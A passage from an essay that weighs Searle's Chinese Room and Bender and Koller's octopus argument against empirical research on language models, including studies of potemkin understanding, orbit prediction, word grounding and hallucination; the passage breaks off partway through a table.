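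The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle observed that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others drive the motors, but he doesn't know that and only has more squiggles to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out only one kind of connection to the world, the kind that runs through a man in the robot's head, and that other kinds might still give the symbols meaning.

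The brain-simulator reply supposes that the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the rule book with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and had the man open and close valves until the answers came out. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who study the brain, distrusted this intuition. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light because the magnet is moving too slowly, they wrote, and it would be a mistake to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic wave. Water pipes might likewise be too slow for people to recognise what they are doing.

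### An argument that predicts no errors

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a strange consequence of Searle's view. If surgeons replaced a person's brain cells one by one with chips that did the same job, the person would go on talking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it, and no listener could tell when.

Searle accepted that behaviour would not settle whether a machine had a mind. He wrote that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that a robot had a mind if it behaved just like a person. But he would give up this belief if he learned that the robot was running a program.

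Searle's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a mistake. If a program has a 30% chance of getting a question wrong, it has that chance whether or not he is right about what it understands. A wrong answer multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, and a right answer multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1, so neither changes the odds. Because his argument makes no prediction, the tests of a successful prediction don't apply to it.

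The Chinese Room argument yields a prediction only with the added assumption that a system without understanding will eventually reveal this in its behavior. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad comes close to assuming this. He doubts that a machine without abilities that draw on senses and movement could pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in written conversation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an opponent of Searle, argued in 2002 that the poor conversation of computers at the time showed that they did not understand language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasons similarly about ChatGPT, which in 2024 answered that it understood English and, minutes later, that it lacked "genuine comprehension".

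If the added claim is true, no rule book could make the man's answers perfect, and the room as Searle described it could not exist. It is reasonable to hold that perfect rule books are imaginary and that real programs always fall short, but that position has to rest on evidence about real programs rather than on the thought experiment. Anyone who holds it also needs a way to tell mistakes that reveal a lack of understanding from ordinary ones, since people who understand a subject make mistakes too.

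### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to identify such mistakes. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each way shows up consistently. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write every haiku wrongly. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to reveal whether a person understands the concept.

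They call a set of questions about a concept a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly would also correctly judge every other use of the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the whole keystone correctly but misjudges at least one other use. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

In the main example given by Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that the word did not rhyme. They argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

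"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. It treated a correct definition as the kind of answer that would show understanding in a person. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they made mistakes when using a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | All seven models | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
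|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% (guessing: 50%) | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The study itself reports 55% for the first task, because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing gives 100%. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the results look worse than they are. That is fair for the first task, but the post also halves the other two rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

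The post's more serious objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for humans. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements about examples as well as the definition, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. This addresses the worry that one definition is too little evidence, but it does not show how people would have done on the same tasks. The post's author still guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models, and takes the study as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

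In a second experiment, which needed no human comparison, the researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its answer fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in less than 2%. But longer reasoning did not help in a third experiment, in which models wrote and answered new questions and then graded their own answers. o3-mini's grade differed from the expected one in 33% of cases, and GPT-4o's in 23%.

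These results show that a correct definition from a model is weaker evidence of ability than the same definition from a person. They fit less well with Searle's view that a computer's understanding is "zero" rather than partial. One might expect a system with no grasp of a concept to guess, but the models did much better than guessing. Their performance also varied widely, although Searle would say that they all understand equally little. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a retest on newer ones.

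### Predicting orbits without gravity

Understanding is easier to define in a narrower subject, such as planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applied to problems that Kepler's description did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of gravitation.

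They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position almost perfectly, with a score above 0.9999 where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Newton's law says that this force is

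F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had worked out the law should need only a few examples to see what the new task was about. Instead its predictions were poor.

To find out what rule the network was following, Vafa and colleagues trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simpler learner given the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases.

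The study shows that excellent prediction does not require knowledge of the underlying law, but the training did not require that law either. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and a good method of fitting ellipses would have been enough. Kepler had no law of gravitation, yet few people would say he understood nothing about orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate, initially random code for each, so the codes did not at first show which intervals were neighbours. The network learned only roughly which intervals were close together, and a circular orbit appeared inside it as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have found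 a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the training data, so that the network learned to correct its own mistakes instead of letting them build up. Then they varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's theory needs only two, because over a short time Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt².

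The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term adds the acceleration a due to the sun's pull, which depends only on the planet's position.

The researchers could read the force almost exactly, with a score of 0.999, from the internal activity of the network that saw two positions. For the network that saw 100, the score for force fell to about 0.9, but the score for the dimensions of the ellipse was 0.998. The first network therefore worked more like Newton, using forces, and the second more like Kepler, fitting an ellipse. The second also predicted better over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors.

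Searle's argument applies equally to both networks, since both run programs, but changing the network's input was enough to make the force appear. This is a problem for anyone who takes the orbit study as a sign that programs cannot understand. Dreyfus could reply that the researchers supplied the insight by choosing two positions. They chose that number because they knew Newton's theory, and they also had to know what to look for inside the network.

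### The board inside the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) found earlier evidence that a network can represent its subject and not just surface patterns in its data. They trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which placing a disc can turn over lines of the opponent's discs. The lists gave the squares where players had put discs but did not show the board or indicate that one existed. To know which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of who owns each square as discs are turned over.

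The researchers successfully trained a smaller program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the activity to represent one disc as a different colour. The network's next moves then fitted the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the internal board affects the network's moves.

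Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, with a less favourable result. After further training to draw the whole board, one type of network often got discs wrong but drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. When it learned new tasks about the game, it also tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Other researchers examined the calculations inside an Othello network and described them as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many small rules rather than a single procedure. These findings are compatible with Li's, because a network can use many small rules to track the board well enough to play legally, without relying on that record of the board for other purposes as a person would.

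*Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (Kim, 2026) reviews similar evidence from larger models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Llama-2, which had learned only from text, represented places by something close to their latitude and longitude, and events by their dates. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that models of images and models of language arrange concepts in increasingly similar ways as they improve. Others have since found the same among scientific models of molecules, materials and proteins.

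Kim argues that the world itself best explains this similarity, since the models have little else in common. The inference is weaker for pictures and text, because people chose what to photograph and write about, and the similarity may come partly from those choices. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues showed that the usual measures of similarity rise with the size of the network. Much of the overall similarity disappeared after they corrected for this, but concepts close together in one model still tended to be close together in another.

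The claim that machines without understanding will show it in their behavior does poorly as a prediction. It easily passes the timing test, since Descartes made a version of it in 1637, but on its own it is no more specific than his claim that a machine will fail at something. Mancoridis and colleagues made it specific, though by then researchers had documented many similar inconsistencies. It also does poorly on the reason and rival tests, because anyone who thinks that networks learn a patchwork of useful patterns would expect the same errors without mentioning understanding. The evidence on persistence is mixed. Some models that reason before answering rarely contradicted themselves, and the force appeared in the orbit network after changes that Searle's argument treats as irrelevant. But the models' grading of their own answers did not improve in the same way.

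### Do language models undermine the argument?

Some people see language models as real examples of the Chinese Room. As late as 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment as useless because a program that conversed like a native speaker was science fiction. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine words according to probability without access to their meaning. Kim regards this as Searle's intuition in a new form. By 2015 Schank, whose program Searle had attacked, was saying that no computer can understand what people tell it. For someone who already accepts Searle's premises, a fluent language model illustrates well how good a system's answers can be without understanding. But it isn't further evidence for the premises, since an opponent can look at the same model and conclude that it understands.

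The writer Robert Wright, by contrast, argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models have "fatally" undermined Searle's argument. Searle wrote that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", or rules for symbols but no meanings. Wright replies that a language model places each word in a space where nearby words have related meanings. In his simplified example, the two coordinates stand for deadliness and speed, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is therefore closer to the scorpion (a distance of about 3.2) than to the tiger (about 7.3). Real models use thousands of dimensions and learn them from data. Wright says that nothing in Searle's rule book corresponds to this map, and that a model with a camera also connects the word "apple" to actual apples.

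Wright correctly notes that these models contain much more structure than Schank's scripts. But Searle could add the map to the room, and the man could look up the lists of numbers and calculate the distances without knowing that any of them concerned snakes. Searle's answer to the robot reply also applies to the camera. Wright's case therefore depends on defining understanding as information processing comparable to what the brain does when people understand something. He argues that this definition is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to know whether a machine is conscious. He also argues that Searle did not make consciousness a condition of understanding in 1980, although by 2010 Searle was describing it as part of what the argument had shown.

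Kim argues more modestly that language models weaken the intuition behind the argument without refuting it. The thought experiment is persuasive because readers picture a man following fixed rules for unrelated symbols, with no idea what subject they concern. That was a fair picture of AI in 1980, but today's networks learn their own weights and represent related words in related ways. Some can also report on their internal states to a limited extent. Kim proposes replacing the question of whether a machine understands with three questions: how well it captures the structure of the world, whether it has access to its own states, and whether it has experiences. On this view, a language model could do well on the first and partly satisfy the second, while the third would remain open.

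This explains why the room feels less convincing than it used to, but Searle said in 1990 that his argument covers neural networks too, since a man could do their arithmetic by hand. His position remains consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a machine could use language as well as people do in every situation and still not "really" understand it, then real understanding would make no difference to anything the machine says, and no test could detect it. Searle replied to a similar objection that he was asking what understanding is, not how anyone can tell it is there.

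## The octopus test and words for what is seen, felt and done

Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a machine to make mistakes, but a related argument about grounding does. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, used it in 2020 to predict that a model that has learned only from text will eventually show that it does not know what its words refer to. They illustrated the prediction with a story about an octopus and gave an example of a sum that they thought such a model could not do. Other researchers have since looked for this lack of grounding in words like "flower", whose meaning for people includes a smell and a feel.

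### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, which he believed is the position of a program that only handles symbols.

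The dictionary is still useful to a learner who has learned a few words another way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word points to the words it helps define. Nobody can learn every word from definitions alone, because some definitions are circular, as when "big" means "large" and "large" means "big". But someone who learns a fairly small set of words from experience can learn all the others from their definitions. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is without having seen one.

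Harnad suggested that the first words get their meaning from two kinds of sensory representation. One is a copy of what the senses take in, which lets a person judge how alike two horses look. The other keeps only the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and the word "horse" names whatever has those features. He thought a neural network could learn these features. His argument was therefore narrower than Searle's, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes. It applied only to symbolic AI, and Harnad proposed a solution to the problem it raised.

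### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) turned the problem into an in-principle argument about language models. They used "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. For "Open the window!", i is a wish about a real window, which is outside language. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A model trained only to predict text is given many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller concluded that no amount of text would let it learn how the two are related.

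In the octopus test, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Bender and Koller accept that O could keep up small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in response to similar messages. A may well be satisfied with that. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O's reply would reveal that it is not B, if A survived long enough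 to notice.

Bender and Koller considered the objection that O, the octopus, might learn to give good answers without learning meaning. They replied that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But a system that generalises does not have to store every case, whether the cases are messages or Bar-Hillel's infinitely many facts.

The argument is about what a model learns from, not about machines in general. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning if its training also included photographs, or conversations that record whether the listener understood. Searle supposed that the man in the room answers perfectly, but Bender and Koller held that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

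### Three plus five

Bender and Koller's most definite forecast is in an appendix. They had GPT-2 complete the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. "Current" might limit the remark to the models of the time, but "any" and the rest of the paper suggest a permanent limit.

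The forecast was wrong on either reading, and it was already out of date when it was presented at a conference in July 2020. In late May, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text. With some solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all of its two-digit additions right and about 80% of its three-digit ones. Without examples, it got about 77% of the two-digit additions right.

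GPT-3 may have memorised simple sums such as "three plus five equals eight", which must appear in print many times, but memorisation probably does not explain its three-digit additions. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. Its method was unreliable, and it got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right. Even if GPT-3 had memorised every answer, the forecast would still be wrong, because the answers would have come from form alone.

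Another appendix reports GPT-2's advice about the bear, which included strapping the sticks to your chest and running away, or placing them over your head so that your heart would stop. Bender and Koller thought the advice was useless because GPT-2 did not know what the words meant. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but most have also learned from pictures and people's feedback, so they are not the pure language models that the argument was about.

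The bear attack is a poor test of grounding. The US National Park Service generally advises people to play dead when a brown bear attacks and to fight back against a black bear. A person can learn this by reading the advice, but may not know it even after a lifetime of handling sticks.

### Has anyone tested the octopus?

The best defence of the story is that no language model has been in O's position. O has listened to two people who mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days. GPT-3 was trained on much of the internet, presumably including advice about bears and instructions for building catapults, so its success does not show that O would succeed.

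That is correct, but it weakens the argument. If O fails because it has read too little about catapults, its lack of contact with ropes and coconuts is not the reason. A person who had heard nothing but small talk could not design a catapult either. Bender and Koller also wrote that the amount of text does not matter and that O may listen for as long as it likes. Their defenders can reply that listening longer would only give O more small talk. But if a wider range of text would help, we can learn little from the story about models that have read about almost everything.

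Bender and Koller described two purer tests. In one, a model is trained on a huge number of Java programs, without any record of what they do, and then has to give a program's output. In the other, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They called both tests ridiculous, and meant them to be, because nothing in the training connects programs with outputs or words with pictures. But real collections of Java code contain automatic checks that state what a program should produce for a given input, and Bender and Koller accepted that a model able to recognise these checks might learn from them.

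Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, responds differently to the success of language models. He writes that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but he still denies that it understands. He suggests that the people who wrote the training text had learned their words from experience, and that language on such a scale has regularities which partly make up for the model's lack of that experience. He would look for grounding in a robot that can do everything a person can, not in conversation alone. This position is reasonable, but it no longer predicts any particular mistake in a model's text.

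### Rating 4,442 words

If text leaves something out, the gap should be most noticeable in words for what people see, feel and do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated. People had rated, for example, how exciting a word is, how much they experience a flower by smelling it, and how much they experience it by moving their torso. The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Google's PaLM and Gemini.

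People disagree about such things, so the researchers first measured how closely one person's ratings match another's. They then counted how often a model's ratings matched a person's at least that closely, within statistical uncertainty. Each count covers every combination of a model and a feature.

| Kind of feature | Examples | Model matched people as well as people match each other |
|---|---|---|
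| Neither sensory nor motor | Excitement, size, how easy a thing is to imagine | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | Smell, taste, touch | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | Movements of the hand, foot or torso | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on sensory and motor features belonged to GPT-4.

A second analysis treated each word as a point whose coordinates are its ratings, and tested whether words that are close together for people are also close together for a model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the OpenAI models scored only about 0.02 lower on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but 0.21 lower on motor features. The Google models scored more than 0.2 lower on both sensory and motor features, with no significant difference between the two. On this measure, the finding that agreement is worst for movement therefore holds only for the OpenAI models.

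Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weakness on movement. Knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or people may write about movement less often. If the second is right, the weakness comes from a gap in the data, and anyone who regards language models as statistical learners would expect it without any theory of grounding.

In the same comparison, GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained only on text. The models trained on images agreed more closely with people, especially on features connected with sight. How strongly a feature was connected with sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between features for OpenAI's models and 26% for Google's.

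Images are probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. It also improved greatly on taste, which no picture contains. On taste, GPT-3.5 matched individual people less well than they matched each other, by 2.79 standard deviations, while GPT-4's shortfall was 0.05. Several generations of models have appeared since Xu and colleagues submitted their paper on these four models in November 2023.

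### What models leave out when nobody asks

A newer study, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), suggests that models contain more information about such features than their answers include. It tested 21 models on abstract words such as "justice", which people tend to explain through experience. Someone asked about art might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

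In one experiment, researchers asked models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, a task German speakers had done in an earlier study. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. They then compared the mix of answers for each word with the human mix. The correlation with people was about 0.38 for the best model, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment, with other words and categories, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better, and the models' answers resembled each other much more than they resembled people's.

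Models came much closer to human performance when rating words than when listing. When asked to rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to colour, touch, emotion and so on, the best model reached 0.76, not far below the human figure of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human figure when rating and only 32% when listing.

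The gap in listing is large, but it doesn't fit the argument from grounding neatly. Models mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did and word associations more often, but they mentioned senses and movement about as often, though for different words. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet as assistants, were moderately closer to people, so part of the gap comes from the way companies train chatbots. The human figures also compare averages over many people, and one person asked ten times, as each model was, would probably match the average less well. Still, the gap remained when Chlapanis and colleagues varied the wording, the number of answers and the statistics, and when they looked at models that can process images.

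The gap in rating is easier to narrow. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of words and tested it on other words. Its agreement with people, measured by the distances between words, rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, that version also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

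The model had no body, so this result is a problem for the claim that such knowledge requires one. But the ratings came from people with bodies, and the model may mainly have learned how people use a rating scale. A version trained on similar information as questions and answers improved very little at rating. The model's original scores also cast doubt on how much images had helped GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini can process images too, yet before the extra training its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, the worst of the eleven features.

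### Adding pictures to a model of text

Commercial models differ in too many ways to show what pictures contribute. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) changed only the numbers that represent words at the start of training. These are normally random, but for words that label things in photographs, Bylinina calculated them from those parts of the photographs. The starting numbers for "banana" therefore summarized what bananas look like. The model then trained on about 10 million words of text, with no more pictures.

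The models with this head start scored 1.3 percentage points higher on average on a test of what objects are like, and the gain appeared in all nine versions. In another test, a model had to rate "A cucumber is green" above "A dune is green", and the gain was 2.2 to 2.9 points across three repetitions. As one would expect, grammar did not improve.

Bylinina then used AI-generated pictures to give a visual start to 1,155 more words, which brought no further gain. Each generated scene contained about six of the target words, so the words ended up with similar numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity was 0.71, compared with 0.002 for words from real photographs. The new numbers gave the model very little information about any particular word, so the result doesn't show that pictures had stopped helping. A more serious problem is that the words with visual starts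 were also the common ones. After Bylinina corrected for this, pairs of words with a visual start gained no more than other pairs. The experiment therefore shows that pictures help a little, but not that they help the pictured words in particular.

A network can also learn to connect words with scenes when nobody sets it that task. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was going on. They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing told the network that a book in the notes had anything to do with the spoken word "book". For 100 nouns they calculated

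G = average of log(P(word | matching scene) ÷ P(word | different scene)),

which is positive if the right scene makes the word more likely. For instance, if a note about a book raises the probability of "book" as the next spoken word from 0.05 to 0.20, the contribution to G is log 4 ≈ 1.4.

The networks learned the connection just by predicting the next word. Certain parts of their middle layers carried information from the scene to the point where the network chose the word. Transformers and a newer design, the state-space model, did this, but an older design, the LSTM, did not.

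The scenes in the main experiment were written descriptions, so the network was connecting symbols with other symbols. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used photographs, which partly answers this objection. The result is consistent with Bender and Koller, who allowed that a model could learn meaning from data that pair language with something else. It also shows that, given such data, learning to predict the next word is enough to connect the two.

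### Matching words to pictures without captions

The most direct challenge to the octopus argument comes from models that learned from text and images separately. Bender and Koller wrote that O could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects because it had never observed one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys research suggesting that text contains more information that could help identify objects than Bender and Koller supposed.

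The method matches words to images without captions by comparing distances. Suppose a text model puts "cat" 1 unit from "dog", "dog" 4 units from "truck" and "cat" 5 units from "truck". An image model has sorted photographs into three unlabelled groups, with P 4 units from Q, Q 1 unit from R, and P 5 units from R. All the distances agree only if P is trucks, Q is dogs and R is cats.

Real distances never agree so exactly, but the method often works. Schnaus and colleagues used it on ten categories, which can be matched with ten words in 3,628,800 ways, and in the best cases every match was right. They also built a program that named photographs without having seen any labelled examples. It was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

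At least for common objects, this contradicts the claim that form alone carries too little information to connect words with things. But it falls well short of counting jumping dogs. The researchers also chose the ten words and supplied the method of comparison, so O would need a set of pictures and the idea of comparing distances.

Knowing a few words makes it much easier to learn others. In a simulation by Aho and colleagues, a learner had to match two new words to two new pictures, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The learner was right about 80% of the time when it already knew 21 other pairs and about 90% when it knew 83. Similarly, in Harnad's dictionary, a small set of words learned from experience makes it possible to learn the rest.

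Translation is a version of Harnad's easier case, in which the learner already has a first language. Lample and colleagues lined up the word maps of English and other European languages without a bilingual dictionary. For common pairs such as English and Spanish, the word-for-word translations were at least as good as those from methods that had a dictionary. Bender and Koller wrote that accurate translation learned from separate texts would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead infer that translation doesn't require understanding. That reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it every time a model succeeds is no longer making predictions.

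The octopus argument easily passes the specificity test, because it names a particular sum, which few critics have done. It passes the timing test less clearly, since GPT-2 had already failed at the sum and the bear example when Bender and Koller wrote about them. The sum also fails the persistence test, because a larger model trained in the same way could do it. The later studies of ratings and free listing fit the general idea better, but Bender and Koller did not predict their results. The results do not clearly pass the reason or rival tests either, since chatbot training and a shortage of writing about movement could explain much of them. The poor match in free listing is the best remaining evidence for a lasting difference, because it did not improve in larger models.

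### Can shared structure give words a meaning?

Ramidi and Scharp think the similarity between text and images undermines the octopus argument and helps solve the symbol grounding problem. On this view, what a representation is about depends at least partly on its place in a structure that corresponds to the structure of the things represented. O has learned how "coconut" relates to "rope", "palm" and thousands of other words. If those relations correspond to relations between things on the islands, O's word is connected with coconuts even though O has never seen one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further and argues that meanings may be grounded in other symbols.

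In 1928 Max Newman, later Polanyi's opponent in the Manchester debate, objected that structure alone is too easy to find, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit any given structure. The words on the cable might then correspond to seashells or numbers just as well as to coconuts and ropes.

Defenders can answer that only some relations count, such as how similar two things look, and that a large system of concepts leaves few good alternatives to the correct matching between words and pictures. Roads and Love found that the correct matching becomes easier to identify as the number of concepts grows. With three words, several matchings may fit about equally well, but with thousands, nearly all the wrong ones fit badly.

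Ramidi and Scharp are cautious about what the shared structure represents. It might come from the methods researchers use to build these models, from the way human brains work, or from conditions on Earth, since people produced all the data. They also point out that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, and that pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The structures correspond just as they do for horses, but dragons don't exist. Referring to something real must therefore take more than a correspondence between words and pictures, and O would need some other way to find out that the island has coconuts and no dragons.

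## Invented facts

A language model can also refer to a particular thing that does not exist, such as a dissertation nobody wrote. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong, and two also named the wrong university.

An answer like this is a hallucination, a statement that a model makes fluently and confidently but that is false or has no source. Critics often cite hallucinations as proof that language models have words but no connection to the world those words describe. Hallucinations would count as a successful prediction only if somebody expected them for this reason, and if people who explain them differently had less reason to expect them.

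### What the critics expected

None of the older arguments predicted this particular error. Dreyfus thought that no program could cope with everyday language, and Searle imagined a program whose answers were as good as a native speaker's. Bender and Koller's octopus comes closer, but when it does not know what a message is about, it sends back a vague compliment. Hallucinations usually contain specific details, such as dates or titles, which the octopus avoids.

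Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known early statement in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They started from the claim that form cannot yield meaning, and wrote that a language model produces text without intending to tell anyone anything and without any picture of the world or of its readers. They thought the text seems coherent because readers automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions.

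To illustrate this, Bender, Gebru and colleagues printed GPT-3's biography of Dmitry Utkin, a commander of the Russian mercenary group Wagner. According to GPT-3, Utkin had been a member of the Russian parliament since 2016 and had advised Ramzan Kadyrov when Kadyrov was head of Chechnya, apparently before 2004. Utkin never sat in parliament, and Kadyrov became head of Chechnya only in 2007. They introduced the passage as an example of coherent text, not of false text. They were more concerned that models would repeat the prejudices in their training data and that people would trust the results.

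Their statement is not a very specific prediction of hallucination. If nothing ties a model's text to the world, we should expect false statements, but we have no reason to expect more about one subject than another. In fact, models often get an obscure person's birthday wrong but seldom Einstein's. The statement also came slightly late, since Joshua Maynez and colleagues had studied hallucinations in machine-written summaries in 2020.

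### A model with no stake in the world

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, offer a much fuller explanation, drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who also influenced Dreyfus. Heidegger held that people see a hammer from the start as a thing for building, which belongs with other tools, tasks and purposes. They do not first see a handle with a head on it and then work out a use for it. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that this web of meanings stays in order because people live in time, are always in some mood and care how things turn out.

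A transformer reproduces part of the web by representing each word with information from other words in the passage, which captures how words relate to each other. Ackermann and Emanuilov call the model's space of meanings "flat" because its words refer only to other words and nothing matters to the model. Since training rewards text that sounds right and the model always has to produce another word, they conclude that it will inevitably invent things when a question depends on what the flat space leaves out.

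When asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, a model may describe how Galileo's telescope affected Aristotle's philosophy, because these names and topics often occur together. People who know when the two men lived can rule this out at once. The model often has this information too, since it gives the right dates when asked directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the newest models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to "scaffolding", such as search tools and further training, which they think hides the limit without removing it.

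They also list the errors that each missing part of human life should cause, with examples from GPT-4.

| What the model lacks | Predicted error | Example from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
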